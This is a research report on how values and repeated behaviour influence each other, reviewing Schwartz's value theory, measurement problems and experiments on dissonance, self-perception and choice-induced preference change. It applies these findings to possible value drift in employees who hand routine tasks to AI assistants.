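# How values and behaviour change each other over time, and what this means for modelling value drift in people who use AI

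## What values are and what the two-way claim says

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security or helping others, that a person uses as a guide in many situations and ranks against other goals. Psychologists have mostly studied values as causes of behaviour. For example, a person who ranks security high may avoid dark streets at night or vote for a party that promises order. The two-way claim adds that what people do repeatedly also changes what they value. Researchers have studied this effect much less, which Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, attribute to the field's emphasis on stability.

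The claim matters for AI because an assistant that takes over part of someone's working day changes what that person does. If repeated action shapes values, the new routine could change that person's values too, without anyone intending it.

### Schwartz's definition and his circle

The definition above follows Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) calls Schwartz's theory the most widely used account of values in psychology. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines values as "desirable, transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles in people's ...". "Transsituational" means that a value such as honesty applies to work, sport and family life. "Varying in importance" means that a value can matter more to some people than to others. Nearly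 everyone approves of helpfulness, but people differ in what they will give up for it.

Most actions involve several values. Going to church, in Schwartz's example, may serve tradition, conformity and security at the expense of pleasure and novelty, so the trade-off among these values guides the choice. People seldom notice this trade-off. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, adds that people become aware of their values mainly when an action makes two values they cherish conflict, so a value could weaken without the person noticing.

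Schwartz derives ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of coordinated social life and the survival needs of groups. Nine of the values fall into four broad categories.

| Group | Values | What a person who ranks them high seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Status and control; success by social standards |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close by; the welfare of all people and of nature |
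| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; novelty and challenge |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and order; restraint; respect for inherited customs |

The tenth, hedonism, has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges all ten values in a circle. Adjacent values share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict, as self-enhancement does with self-transcendence and openness to change does with conservation. For example, time spent on personal success can't also be spent helping a neighbour. Samples from 67 countries show roughly this arrangement.

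Two values are opposed when acting on one violates the other, even if they are not opposite in meaning. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. No single act can serve both sets of values, but the same person can comply on one occasion and refuse on another.

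Bardi and colleagues also tested whether changes in values follow the same pattern. They tracked 811 school students in and around Germany for nine months, two groups of British undergraduates for three months and for a year, and 135 Australian adults for two years. They then looked at which changes in each person's values went together. The changes formed roughly the same circle. When one value rose, its neighbours tended to rise slightly and its opposites tended to fall.

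This tendency has many exceptions. Two underlying dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in the change scores. Among the students followed for three months, the neighbouring values of stimulation and hedonism moved in opposite directions. The scoring is also a concern, because in three of the four studies the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores, so a rise in one value had to be offset by a fall elsewhere. Bardi and colleagues reply that the arithmetic doesn't require the fall to occur in the value that is the opposite in the theory. That seems right, but the falls are still only relative. Someone whose benevolence score drops may care about other people as much as ever and care more about something else.

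### Preferences, attitudes, habits and traits

A preference is a liking for one option over another, such as tea over coffee. It is narrower and easier to change than a value, and it does not guide broad decisions such as choosing a career.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a thing, person or policy, such as approval of a new cycle lane. Attitudes can express values, but inferring a value from an attitude is risky. Schwartz points out that a person who ranks freedom of speech first among national goals may be tolerant of others, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

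Habits are actions that people repeat in a familiar setting with little thought, like checking the phone at breakfast. A habit can last longer than the value that started it. For example, a man may keep attending his parents' church for years after he stops caring about tradition.

Personality traits are the hardest to distinguish from values because the same word often names both. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness as their example. A person has the trait if he tends to act kindly, and holds the value if being kind is an important motive for him. A short-tempered father who thinks kindness matters more than almost anything has the value without much of the trait. Steinert adds that people may explain an action by citing a trait, but they justify it by citing a value. Some researchers dispute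 the distinction and regard values as surface expressions of traits. Lake and colleagues grant that one finding supports this view: traits predict later values better than values predict later traits.

These distinctions determine what counts as support for the two-way claim. An experiment in which choosing a product makes people like it more shows that behaviour can change a preference. It does not show whether behaviour can also change a goal that a person applies at work, at home and when voting, which is a harder question to answer.

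### How researchers measure values

Researchers mostly measure values by having people report them. Milton Rokeach, an earlier theorist of values, had respondents rank two lists of 18 abstract values from most to least important. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important each of 56 items, such as social justice, is as a guiding principle in their lives. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is simpler and does not mention values. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "it is important to him to be rich", and mark on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. Schwartz proposed a version with 21 descriptions for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll.

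Because values are desirable by definition, people tend to rate nearly all of them as important. Lake and colleagues therefore showed respondents 21 sets of five values and had them pick the most and least important in each set, which forces a ranking.

People may report values they don't really hold. Schwartz answers this objection with studies that link people's reported values to their voting, their choice of university subject and other behaviour. He also cites research in Finland and Israel in which people's wish to look good was unrelated to how important they said their values were.

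Even an honest answer can change when the value hasn't, partly because of how people use a rating scale. Some people mark almost everything as very important, and a respondent in a generous mood at the second sitting will raise every score. Subtracting the person's average removes this effect, but it also makes every score relative to the others.

A more serious problem is that an item's wording can make answers depend on people's circumstances rather than their values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart classified people as materialists or post-materialists by the goals they chose for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. Schwartz recounts that Clarke and colleagues replaced that item with "creating more jobs" and found that the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item yields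 more during inflation. Answers can therefore change with the economy even if respondents' values don't. In a study of AI users, an item such as "I answer my colleagues' questions myself" would have the same problem, because agreement would fall once an assistant took over the answering, whatever the respondent valued.

A noisy scale will also make a value look changeable even if the value is stable, as Bardi and Goodwin warn. Each value is measured with a handful of items, and answers to them do not always agree. In Bardi and colleagues' school sample, a standard index of agreement among items, with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.79 for achievement to 0.47 for tradition.

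Bardi and Goodwin nevertheless define value change as a change in how a person rates or ranks values on a questionnaire, reasoning that people know what their values are. This definition is easy to apply but broad. They accept that it counts even a brief shift in the laboratory as a temporary change in values. If a value is a guide across many situations, a changed score is better treated as evidence of a changed value, and that evidence becomes strong only when the change appears again on another day and in questions about other parts of life.

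### Averages, relative positions and passing shifts

Psychologists distinguish mean-level change, which is a shift in a group's average score on a value, from rank-order stability, which is the extent to which people keep their positions relative to one another on that value between two measurements. Suppose five colleagues answer a values questionnaire twice. If each scores one point lower on benevolence the second time, the group's average falls but their order stays the same. If instead two scores rise and two fall by the same amount, the order may change even though the average does not.

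Rank-order stability and average change need to be reported separately, because each can miss changes in values. Among the German school students, average benevolence fell and average power rose over the school year, yet the students' rankings relative to one another stayed largely the same. High rank-order stability therefore doesn't prove that values haven't changed. If a whole workforce adopted the same AI assistant and everyone's values moved the same way, the ranking of employees could stay exactly as it was. Averages can miss change too. In the Australian sample, people who had been through more upheaval changed more in how much they valued tradition, but in no common direction, so a comparison of averages would have missed it.

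A temporary value shift changes which values matter most to a person during one task, and fades afterwards. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, separate "value traits", meaning what matters to a person in general, from "value states", meaning what matters to the person in one situation. Seven times a day for a week, they asked 374 people what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. A devoted friend may rate benevolence near zero while filling in a tax return and still care as much about her friends in general. A questionnaire given straight after a task can pick up the state, so a study of lasting change needs another measurement well after the task.

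### Value drift

Value drift in people is a gradual change in a person's values that the person did not set out to make. For example, someone has drifted if, after ten years in a sales job, winning matters more to him than it used to. Someone who resolves to become more generous and succeeds has not drifted, because she intended the change. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad. A timid person who comes to prize independence after years of running a team has also drifted, and may be glad of it.

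Writers on AI safety use the phrase "value drift" more broadly. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Dakara applies it both to people and to AI systems whose goals change in unintended ways as they learn. This report is about drift in people who use AI, which is a separate problem from drift in the systems themselves.

### Two effects and the evidence each needs

The two-way claim is that a person's values influence what they later do (the value-to-behaviour effect) and that what they do influences what they later value (the behaviour-to-value effect). Either effect could exist without the other. Much of the research on both is about value-expressive behaviour, meaning actions that serve or display a particular value. For example, lending things to neighbours can express benevolence.

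A correlation between values and behaviour does not show which one influenced the other. If people who rank benevolence high also lend more, the value may have produced the lending, the lending may have strengthened the value, or a friendly neighbourhood may have encouraged both. Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that people in jobs with freedom of choice come to value self-direction more, and that people also choose their circumstances partly by their values. The effect of these jobs does not show that behaviour changes values, because a job brings pay, colleagues and expectations as well as daily acts of deciding for oneself.

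To show that a value affects behaviour, researchers need to measure the value first and the behaviour later, and to account for how the person was already behaving. It helps if someone else also reports the behaviour. In *Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents*, Ohana, Schwartz (Seth, not Shalom) and colleagues (2026) used a design that can test for effects in both directions. They surveyed 180 adolescents four times over two years. The adolescents reported their own values, and both they and their parents reported the adolescents' aggression.

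To show that behaviour changes values, researchers need to measure behaviour first and values later. This effect is harder to establish than the effect of values on behaviour. People choose most of their actions partly based on their values, so an act that comes before a change in values may only have been the first sign of that change. The best remedy is to randomly assign who performs the action. Researchers must then measure the value after a delay, using questions that cover more than the action itself. Lake and colleagues write that repeatedly acting in ways that express a value could strengthen it, but they take this from earlier theory about how people organise knowledge in memory and do not test it.

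### An employee and her assistant

An employee in an accounts department, for example, might value helping her colleagues. They write to her a dozen times a day to ask how to claim for a train ticket, why a spreadsheet won't add up, or whom to contact about a late invoice. She has always answered these questions herself, often taking time from her own work. In January she starts to let an AI assistant answer. She checks each reply at first, but by the summer she no longer does.

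On Schwartz's map her value is benevolence, which lies opposite achievement and power. A value-to-behaviour effect would mean that her ranking of benevolence in January influenced how she used the assistant afterwards. That influence could go either way, since she might take up the assistant eagerly to get her colleagues answers sooner, or hold back because she thinks help should come from a person. A colleague might hand all his requests to the assistant to protect his own targets. Skimina and colleagues discuss such acts, which express one value in some people and the opposing value in others. Earlier researchers called them "value-ambivalent". The two motives can cancel out in a correlation and hide a real influence of values.

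A behaviour-to-value effect would mean that months of handing over the requests changed how much helping colleagues matters to her. Helping might come to matter less, and her own achievement would then probably matter more, given how the circle arranges values. Helping might also come to matter more, if the assistant handles the tedious questions and leaves her time for colleagues in real trouble.

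Several other changes could be mistaken for this effect. She will type fewer replies, but only because her routine has changed. She may grow fond of the assistant, which is an attitude, or think only about speed on the afternoon before the accounts close, which is a temporary shift. Her manager may have raised everyone's targets in the month the assistant arrived, and the targets may explain the change. Better evidence would come from settings where the assistant plays no part, such as whether she still stays late to show a new colleague how the accounts work, and whether she gives helping people she sees every day the same rank as before in a general questionnaire the following winter.

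## How an action could change a value

The employee in the accounts department ranks helping colleagues high, but that alone does not determine what she does with her assistant. When a question arrives, she may be thinking about her own deadlines, or she may see nothing unhelpful in passing the question on. The value affects what she does only if it comes to mind and she sees the act as serving it. The second condition also matters when acts influence values, because she can hardly learn anything about her values from an act unless she connects the two.

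### How a value influences behaviour

*How Do Values Affect Behavior?* (Sagiv and Roccas, 2021) groups the ways values influence behaviour under three principles: accessibility, interpretation and control.

Accessibility concerns whether a value comes to mind. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of 25 experiments, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) write that a value affects behaviour only once something has activated it. A person need not rank a value high for this to happen. For example, a film can bring pleasure to mind in someone who cares little about it. In one experiment the review describes, students were more likely to cooperate in a game after researchers made self-transcendence values more accessible.

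Interpretation concerns what people take a situation or an act to mean. For example, one person may read a colleague's message as a plea for help, while another reads it as an interruption. Control concerns how far people use their values to guide what they do, such as when they plan a meal or choose a profession. Russo and colleagues add that acting consistently with one's values raises well-being and self-esteem, which makes people more likely to act that way again.

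*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, by Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), tested the role of interpretation. They argue that a value can motivate someone only through a "value-instantiating belief", a belief that a particular act serves or harms that value. A person who cares about nature will favour electric cars if she thinks they are cleaner than the alternatives, and oppose them if she thinks they do more damage.

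In their experiment, 1,724 online participants, mostly American, filled in a values questionnaire and then read three short scenarios. The researchers randomly varied how they described the choice in each. In one scenario, an immigrant applied for an IT job. Some participants read that he had faced discrimination, some read that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment, and the rest read neither. Among those who read about discrimination, each extra point on the value of equality and justice was associated with a 0.46-point higher rating of the hire on a seven-point scale. Among those who read about the accusation, each extra point was associated with a 0.32-point lower rating. The other two scenarios, about sharing a ride with a stranger and enrolling in a course, showed the same reversal, though much more weakly for the course.

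So beliefs about an act can reverse the effect of a value. The claim that values work *only* through such beliefs is harder to support, because values also predicted people's ratings in the neutral versions, where the researchers supplied no belief. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that participants brought their own beliefs, such as that rides with strangers are unsafe. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment had no condition without beliefs in which to test the claim. Participants also reported only attitudes and intentions, so the experiment didn't measure behaviour, such as hiring someone or getting into a car.

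For the employee, the relevant belief is about whether an answer from the assistant counts as helping. She could change her mind about this in March and start delegating everything while still caring about her colleagues as much as before.

### Bardi and Goodwin's model of value change

Bardi and Goodwin first explain why values usually stay the same. They treat a value as a schema, a mental structure through which people interpret what happens to them. People remember events that fit a schema, forget events that don't, and reinterpret others until they fit. They also rarely think about why they hold their values, so they rarely find a reason to revise them. Change therefore tends to begin with something in the person's surroundings, which can change the value by an automatic route or an effortful one.

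On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved from a collectivist country to an individualist one. Her flatmate invites her to a spa. Because the invitation is in the local language, it evokes the local values, including pleasure, and she thinks less about the cost than she would have at home. The episode makes pleasure slightly more important in her thinking. She doesn't resist the change because she isn't aware of it.

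On the effortful route, something makes the person think about the value itself. When experimenters asked people to write down their reasons for holding a value, many then rated it differently, but those who already had good arguments for it did not. People who are aware of a challenge to a value can also resist it. For example, a very devout person may dismiss a challenge to tradition without considering it. The automatic route can lead into the effortful one if a cue is strong or frequent enough for the person to start noticing it.

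Bardi and Goodwin list five facilitators, or processes that set off a change by one or both routes. These include *priming*, which is exposure to a cue that people associate with a value. For example, Chinese speakers fluent in English gave individualistic values more priority if they answered a values questionnaire in English than if they answered it in Chinese. In *adaptation*, people adjust to new circumstances by downgrading values they can't pursue and upgrading those that their surroundings reward. In *identification*, people take on the values of a group or person, as new employees did in one study after spending time with mentors.

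*Consistency maintenance* means bringing one's values into line with one's self-image or conduct. Rokeach had people rank their values and then interpreted the ranking in an unflattering way, for example as selfish. This made them dissatisfied with themselves, which led them to change their values. *Persuasion* means direct attempts to change values through the media, schools or employers. Bardi and Goodwin expect it to have little effect, because people resist messages that challenge values so central to how they see themselves.

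Only some of these processes involve the person's own behaviour. Priming and persuasion can work on someone who only reads or listens. In the model, behaviour changes values mainly through consistency maintenance, and through adaptation when a new situation requires people to act differently. Russo and colleagues place consistency maintenance mainly on the effortful route. Bardi and Goodwin's own account is broader, since they suggest that seeing oneself act can also bring a value to mind automatically. Their account fits repeated behaviour better, because people do much of it without thinking.

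### Why a first change usually fades

In this model, a single event leaves the old schema in place, still linked to the rest of the person's thinking. The woman who went to the spa will interpret most of the next week as she always has. For the change to last, the same cue has to recur until the new schema is strong enough to compete with the old one. On the effortful route, repeated challenges have to push the value in the same direction, each reminding the person of her earlier conclusion. Bardi and Goodwin allow, however, that a single event may be enough if it makes the person think hard and connect the value to many parts of life, as a long discussion with friends might.

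This part of the model has had little testing. Of the 25 experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, only two measured values again weeks or months after the task. In one of these, participants spent 30 minutes reading about kindness, recalling their own kind acts and writing an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. Four weeks later, their self-transcendence values were still 0.43 standard deviations higher. This result fits the exception for events that provoke a lot of thought, but it also shows that the effect of a single session need not fade quickly. Russo and colleagues conclude that the psychological mechanisms behind temporary and lasting change remain unclear.

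An employee who gives an assistant a dozen requests a day is certainly acting repeatedly. Whether the repetition pushes the employee's values in one direction depends on why acting would change a value at all, and psychologists have several competing explanations. *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values* (Fischer, 2017) reviewed studies of collective rituals and public speeches and found signs that values follow behaviour or the demands of the situation. This leaves open whether the act or its setting is responsible. Much of the evidence for the explanations below concerns attitudes towards toys, dull tasks and political positions, and these attitudes are probably easier to change than values.

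### Dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts conflict or when they act against their views. They can relieve it by changing their views. Cooper (2019) recounts in *Cognitive Dissonance* that Festinger had earlier explained attitude change by a drive to hold correct opinions, which leads people to change their views when others disagree, but came to find this explanation too narrow.

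OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* describes the classic demonstration. Festinger and Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a very boring task was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was reason enough to lie, but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 persuaded themselves that the task wasn't so bad.

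Dissonance should therefore change people's values when they act freely, and change them much less when an order or a large payment explains what they did. People also have to notice the conflict between their action and their values. Greenwald (1975) sets out the prediction that reminding people of their original view will increase the change, because the reminder makes the inconsistency harder to ignore.

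The prediction for strong values is less simple. Violating a value should feel worse the more it matters to someone, but changing the value is only one way to feel better. In the textbook's example, a student who thinks of himself as hardworking spends his evenings at concerts and fails an exam. He could go back to studying, tell himself that one exam doesn't matter, or decide that he is going to be a record producer and needs to hear a lot of bands. Someone with a strong value seems more likely to change the behaviour, or how they explain it, than to give up the value. Holland, Verplanken and Van Knippenberg (2002) make a similar point about attitudes with the subtitle "the strong guide, the weak follow" in *On the nature of attitude–behavior relations*.

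### Self-perception

Daryl Bem proposed that people who are unsure what they think infer it as an observer would, from what they have done and the circumstances in which they did it. This explanation does not involve discomfort. Someone who notices she has volunteered every weekend this year may conclude that she must care about the charity.

The textbook illustrates this with an experiment by Aronson and Carlsmith about not doing something, which is closer to the employee's case. The researchers told children not to play with a toy they had said they wanted. They threatened some children with mild annoyance and others with real anger and the removal of all the toys. None of the children touched the toy. Afterwards, the children given the mild threat liked the toy less than before, and less than the children given the severe threat did. The difference was still there several weeks later.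 Bem would explain this by saying that a child under a severe threat knows she left the toy alone because of the threat, while a child under a mild threat concludes that she didn't much want it.

Dissonance can explain this result too, since giving up a wanted toy for little reason is uncomfortable. Both theories predict more change when the person seems to have acted freely, but they differ about people with clear prior views. According to Bem, people infer their views from their behaviour only when their own feelings are weak or unclear, so reminding them of their original view should reduce the change. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, as Greenwald points out.

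Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) argued in *Dissonance and self-perception* that each theory is right about different acts. They had people endorse a position they found either acceptable or unacceptable, and some participants could blame any discomfort on something external. If discomfort causes attitude change, these participants should not have changed their attitudes. Those who had endorsed an unacceptable position didn't, which supports dissonance theory. Those who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed their attitudes, which suggests that discomfort was not the cause.

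The division matters for value drift because someone who hands one trivial question to an assistant, then two, then most of them, may never take a step that she would have rejected at the time. Self-perception seems to fit that sequence better than dissonance. It also requires less thought. Zanichelli's *Attitudes and behavior* (2016), a guide to a textbook chapter, links self-perception to simple inferences from one's actions and dissonance to deeper thought about what they imply.

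### Rewarding experience

A simpler possibility is that people act, find out what the activity is like, and come to care more or less about what it offers. *The Role of Action in Attitude Change* (Kelman, 1980) gives the example of someone who enters medical school because he thinks well of medicine. Once there, he has experiences he could not have had outside, which may deepen his commitment, complicate his view of medicine, or put him off altogether.

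Kelman thought psychologists relied too heavily on dissonance. He was in Jerusalem in November 1977 when the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, visited, and he watched Israelis cheer the motorcade of what was technically an enemy state. The share of Israelis who believed Egypt wanted peace rose from about 40% to 90%. If dissonance had caused the change, people should have been uncomfortable, but Kelman saw only joy. He concluded that taking part had made the event more vivid and personal, and had led people to reconsider their views.

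This is an observation about attitudes, and some of the change later reversed. It also can't separate the effect of cheering from that of the visit itself, which would have startled even someone who stayed at home. Kelman raises the further difficulty that an action may be part of a change that has already begun. Some people act to try out a new attitude. For example, the employee might turn to the assistant because she is already tired of being asked for help.

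If experience changes values, it should matter little whether the person had a choice. Someone whose employer makes her use an assistant can still discover that she enjoys the quiet. She doesn't need to reflect on it much either, although a strong prior value may lead her to discount experiences that don't fit it. The direction of the change depends on the experience, so the same act could strengthen a value in one person and weaken it in another.

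By contrast, a reward promised in advance can weaken a person's interest in an activity. The same textbook reports a study in which children who liked drawing with felt-tip markers drew less in their free time after an experimenter promised them an award for it. Children who received the award as a surprise did not lose interest. Self-perception explains this well, since the children who expected an award could conclude that they had been drawing to get it. A company that pays a bonus for helping colleagues might therefore get more help while the bonus lasts but weaken employees' own motive for helping.

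### Adaptation to a new role

People may also change their values to suit a new position, regardless of what they think of any particular act. The main evidence Bardi and Goodwin cite is a longitudinal study by Kohn and Schooler, which found that employees whose jobs required self-directed work had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later. Such jobs reward independence and frustrate people who want to be told what to do. If the frustration continues, those people may eventually decide that the value they can't pursue matters less.

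Security is an exception. Bardi and Goodwin point to surveys in which people rated security as more important after terrorist attacks. They argue that this happens because security meets a basic need, which becomes more pressing when people can't satisfy it. A role that made someone feel unsafe would therefore probably make security more important to them.

Adaptation doesn't depend on free choice, since people have to meet a role's demands whether they like them or not. It can happen without people noticing, through everyday cues, or because they start to think about a value that keeps getting in their way. It overlaps considerably with the other explanations, because a person adapting to a role also sees herself acting differently and finds out what the new behaviour is like. Unlike them, it predicts that the change depends on what the role rewards, so two people who perform the same act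 in differently managed offices could end up with different values. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can test this better than brief experiments.

### Habits

Habit complicates all of these explanations because it weakens the link between the act and the value that started it. The first few times the employee forwards a question, she has to decide to, and her values can influence the decision. After months of repetition in the same setting, seeing a question in her inbox may be enough to make her forward it. She could then keep forwarding questions even if she came to care more about answering them herself.

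Repetition can explain less than it appears to. *Habit and intention in everyday life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) discusses the objection that past behaviour may predict future behaviour only because both reflect the same attitude. Someone who cycled to work every day last year and still does may have a habit, or may just like cycling. To tell which, one would have to see what happened when the liking changed but the setting stayed the same.

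Although a habit depends less on a value, it may still affect what people think they value. Bardi and Goodwin suggest that people may come to justify a repeated behaviour by the value it appears to express. A man who started walking to work because he lost his driving licence might, years later, say he does it because he cares about the environment. He has forgotten the original reason and takes his years of walking as evidence that he cares.

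This inference requires him to notice the habit, and people mostly don't notice a habit while carrying it out. They are more likely to make the inference when someone asks about the behaviour. This is a problem for researchers, because a values questionnaire can prompt the same inference. A respondent who has never thought about how much she values helping may work out an answer on the spot from what she has been doing lately. Her score would then closely match her habits, but it might be a poor predictor of what she would do in a different setting.

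### What the explanations predict for the employee

Suppose the employee chose to use the assistant and is fully aware of what she is doing. In January she forwards it a question from a new colleague who is obviously struggling, and feels bad about it. Dissonance should be strongest in a case like this. She might respond by answering the next question herself. She might also decide that a reply in ten seconds is better help than a reply after lunch, which would change her belief about the act but not her value. That is probably easier than deciding that colleagues matter less, so dissonance could produce a lot of rationalising and very little value drift.

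By the summer she no longer checks the replies and has little discomfort left to relieve, so self-perception becomes the more likely explanation of any change in her values. If she had always helped people without asking herself why, she might look back over six months and conclude that she was never really the helpful one in the office. She should infer less from her behaviour if she already has a clear and settled view that helping matters.

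Now suppose her manager had ordered everyone to use the assistant. She would have an obvious explanation for her behaviour, so dissonance and self-perception should have much less effect. Experience could still change her values. She might enjoy finishing her work by five o'clock and come to care more about achievement, or miss the conversations and realise how much they meant to her. If the manager also began to judge staff only on the number of invoices they processed, adaptation would favour achievement too. The values of a colleague with the same targets but no assistant should then shift in the same direction.

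| Explanation | Free or forced act | Noticed or automatic act | Strong or weak prior value | Prediction for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | More change if free | She has to notice the conflict | A strong value brings more discomfort, but she may change the act or her view of it instead | Helping matters less to her only if she keeps delegating and finds no easier way to justify it |
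| Self-perception | More change if free | She has to notice the act, but needn't think hard about it | More change if weak or unclear | She infers from months of delegating that helping matters less to her |
| Rewarding experience | Change in either case | Change in either case | Probably slower if strong | Achievement matters more if she enjoys the quiet; helping matters more if she misses the contact |
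| Adaptation to a role | Change in either case | Change in either case | Probably slower if strong | Helping matters less if her job stops rewarding it, with or without the assistant |

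## Laboratory experiments on choices, actions and values

For about seventy years, psychologists have run experiments on how people's liking for an object changes after they choose it, and how people's opinions change after they argue against those opinions. Fewer experiments have studied values, and in most of those, researchers try to change a value with cues, feedback or arguments.

### Choosing between two things

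The psychologist Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment in 1956. In the usual version, people rank a set of goods, choose between two of them, and then rank the set again. The chosen item tends to move up in the second ranking and the rejected item down. Psychologists call this "spreading", and for fifty years they took it as evidence that choosing changes what people like. Dissonance theory offers an explanation, since anything attractive about the rejected item is a reason to regret the choice.

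Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. A ranking or rating measures a preference imperfectly, and a choice is a second measurement of the same preference, so it can reveal something the first rating missed.

Suppose that many people rate two posters, a harbour scene and a portrait, and give both a 5. The harbour scene is actually worth 5.5 to them and the portrait 4.5, but the first rating missed the difference. When they choose, 80% take the harbour scene and 20% take the portrait. They then rate both posters again, this time accurately on average, so the chosen poster scores 1 point above the rejected one among people who took the harbour scene and 1 point below it among people who took the portrait. The average gap between chosen and rejected posters is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)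 = 0.6. A researcher who saw the gap grow from 0 to 0.6 might conclude that choosing had made people like their poster more, although nobody's preferences had changed.

Comparing the choosers with people who rank twice without choosing does not solve the problem. Researchers who made this comparison usually left out the choosers, about a quarter of them, who had picked the item they first ranked lower. These were the people most likely to reverse their ranking the second time. The comparison group still contained such people, because its members had made no choice that would identify them. The choosers would therefore show more spreading even if choosing had no effect.

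Chen and Risen prove mathematically that spreading occurs if rankings and choices both partly reflect preferences and rankings contain some error. They also tested the argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Every student had to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it.

Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among students who chose afterwards, the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places. The choice can't have caused this, because the students hadn't made it yet and didn't know they would face that pair. They weren't justifying their first ranking either, because students who later chose their ninth-ranked print had tended to move it up in the second ranking.

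The students in this experiment made a dozen choices and received only one of the posters, so they may have had little to rationalise. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second experiment with 100 students, who knew they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 among those who chose after it. The difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold.

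The artefact accounted for about four fifths of the spreading in the first experiment and about half in the second. The remaining difference in the second is about 0.38 standard deviations, which an experiment with 50 people in each group has only a roughly even chance of detecting. Chen and Risen argued that researchers had to control for what a choice reveals about existing preferences before they could tell whether choosing changes preferences.

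Choosing does seem to change preferences a little, even after correcting for the artefact. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that made this correction, with 2,191 participants in total, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that journals had published mainly the successful studies. When two groups differ by this much, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

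It is still unclear whether people need to remember a choice for it to affect them. An earlier study reported spreading in people with amnesia, which suggested that remembering isn't necessary. Chen and Risen point out that this study did not control for the artefact. In their own experiment, students who had not yet chosen were in much the same position as people who had forgotten choosing, and their rankings spread too.

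The same artefact could mislead a study of AI users. Suppose that everyone in an office scores 5 on benevolence in January, but the true score is 5.5 for half of them and 4.5 for the other half. If 80% of the less benevolent half and 20% of the more benevolent half start using an assistant, then on an accurate questionnaire in summer, users will average 4.7 and non-users 5.3, even if nobody's values have changed. It will look as if the assistant has made people less benevolent. Adjusting for the January scores wouldn't help, because they were all the same. Assigning the assistant at random would remove the problem.

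### Arguing against one's own view

In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, students paid $1 to call a boring task fun later rated it more interesting than students paid $20 did. In this design, called forced or induced compliance, psychologists get people to act against their views and vary how easily people can excuse the act. Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They had students write an essay for a position they opposed, and either reminded them that they could refuse or simply told them to write. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change in students who feel free to refuse. Two meta-analyses estimated this effect at 0.81 and 0.51 standard deviations.

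In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the test on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations with only ten people in each group. Vaidis and colleagues varied choice, not payment, so their results are only indirect evidence about Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment.

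In most laboratories, students first gave their opinion of a rise in tuition fees at least a week before the experiment. When they came in, they read that their university was considering a rise and that a committee was collecting arguments. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour of the rise. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin, but reminded the other that taking part was "completely up to you" and asked for their agreement. Students in the third group got the same reminder but wrote about other policies the university should look into. Everyone then gave their opinion of the rise again.

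| Average answer | Argued for the rise, free to refuse | Argued for the rise, told to write | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference between the two groups that argued for the rise was −0.03 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), which rules out an effect close to the size that earlier studies reported.

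Freely arguing for higher fees did make students more favourable to them, by 0.26 standard deviations, or about half a point on the nine-point scale, compared with writing about other policies. The students who argued for higher fees were still strongly opposed to them. Those who wrote about other policies also became about half a point more favourable, perhaps because people who start near the bottom of a scale can hardly move except upwards. The essay therefore does not explain the whole one-point increase among students who argued for higher fees.

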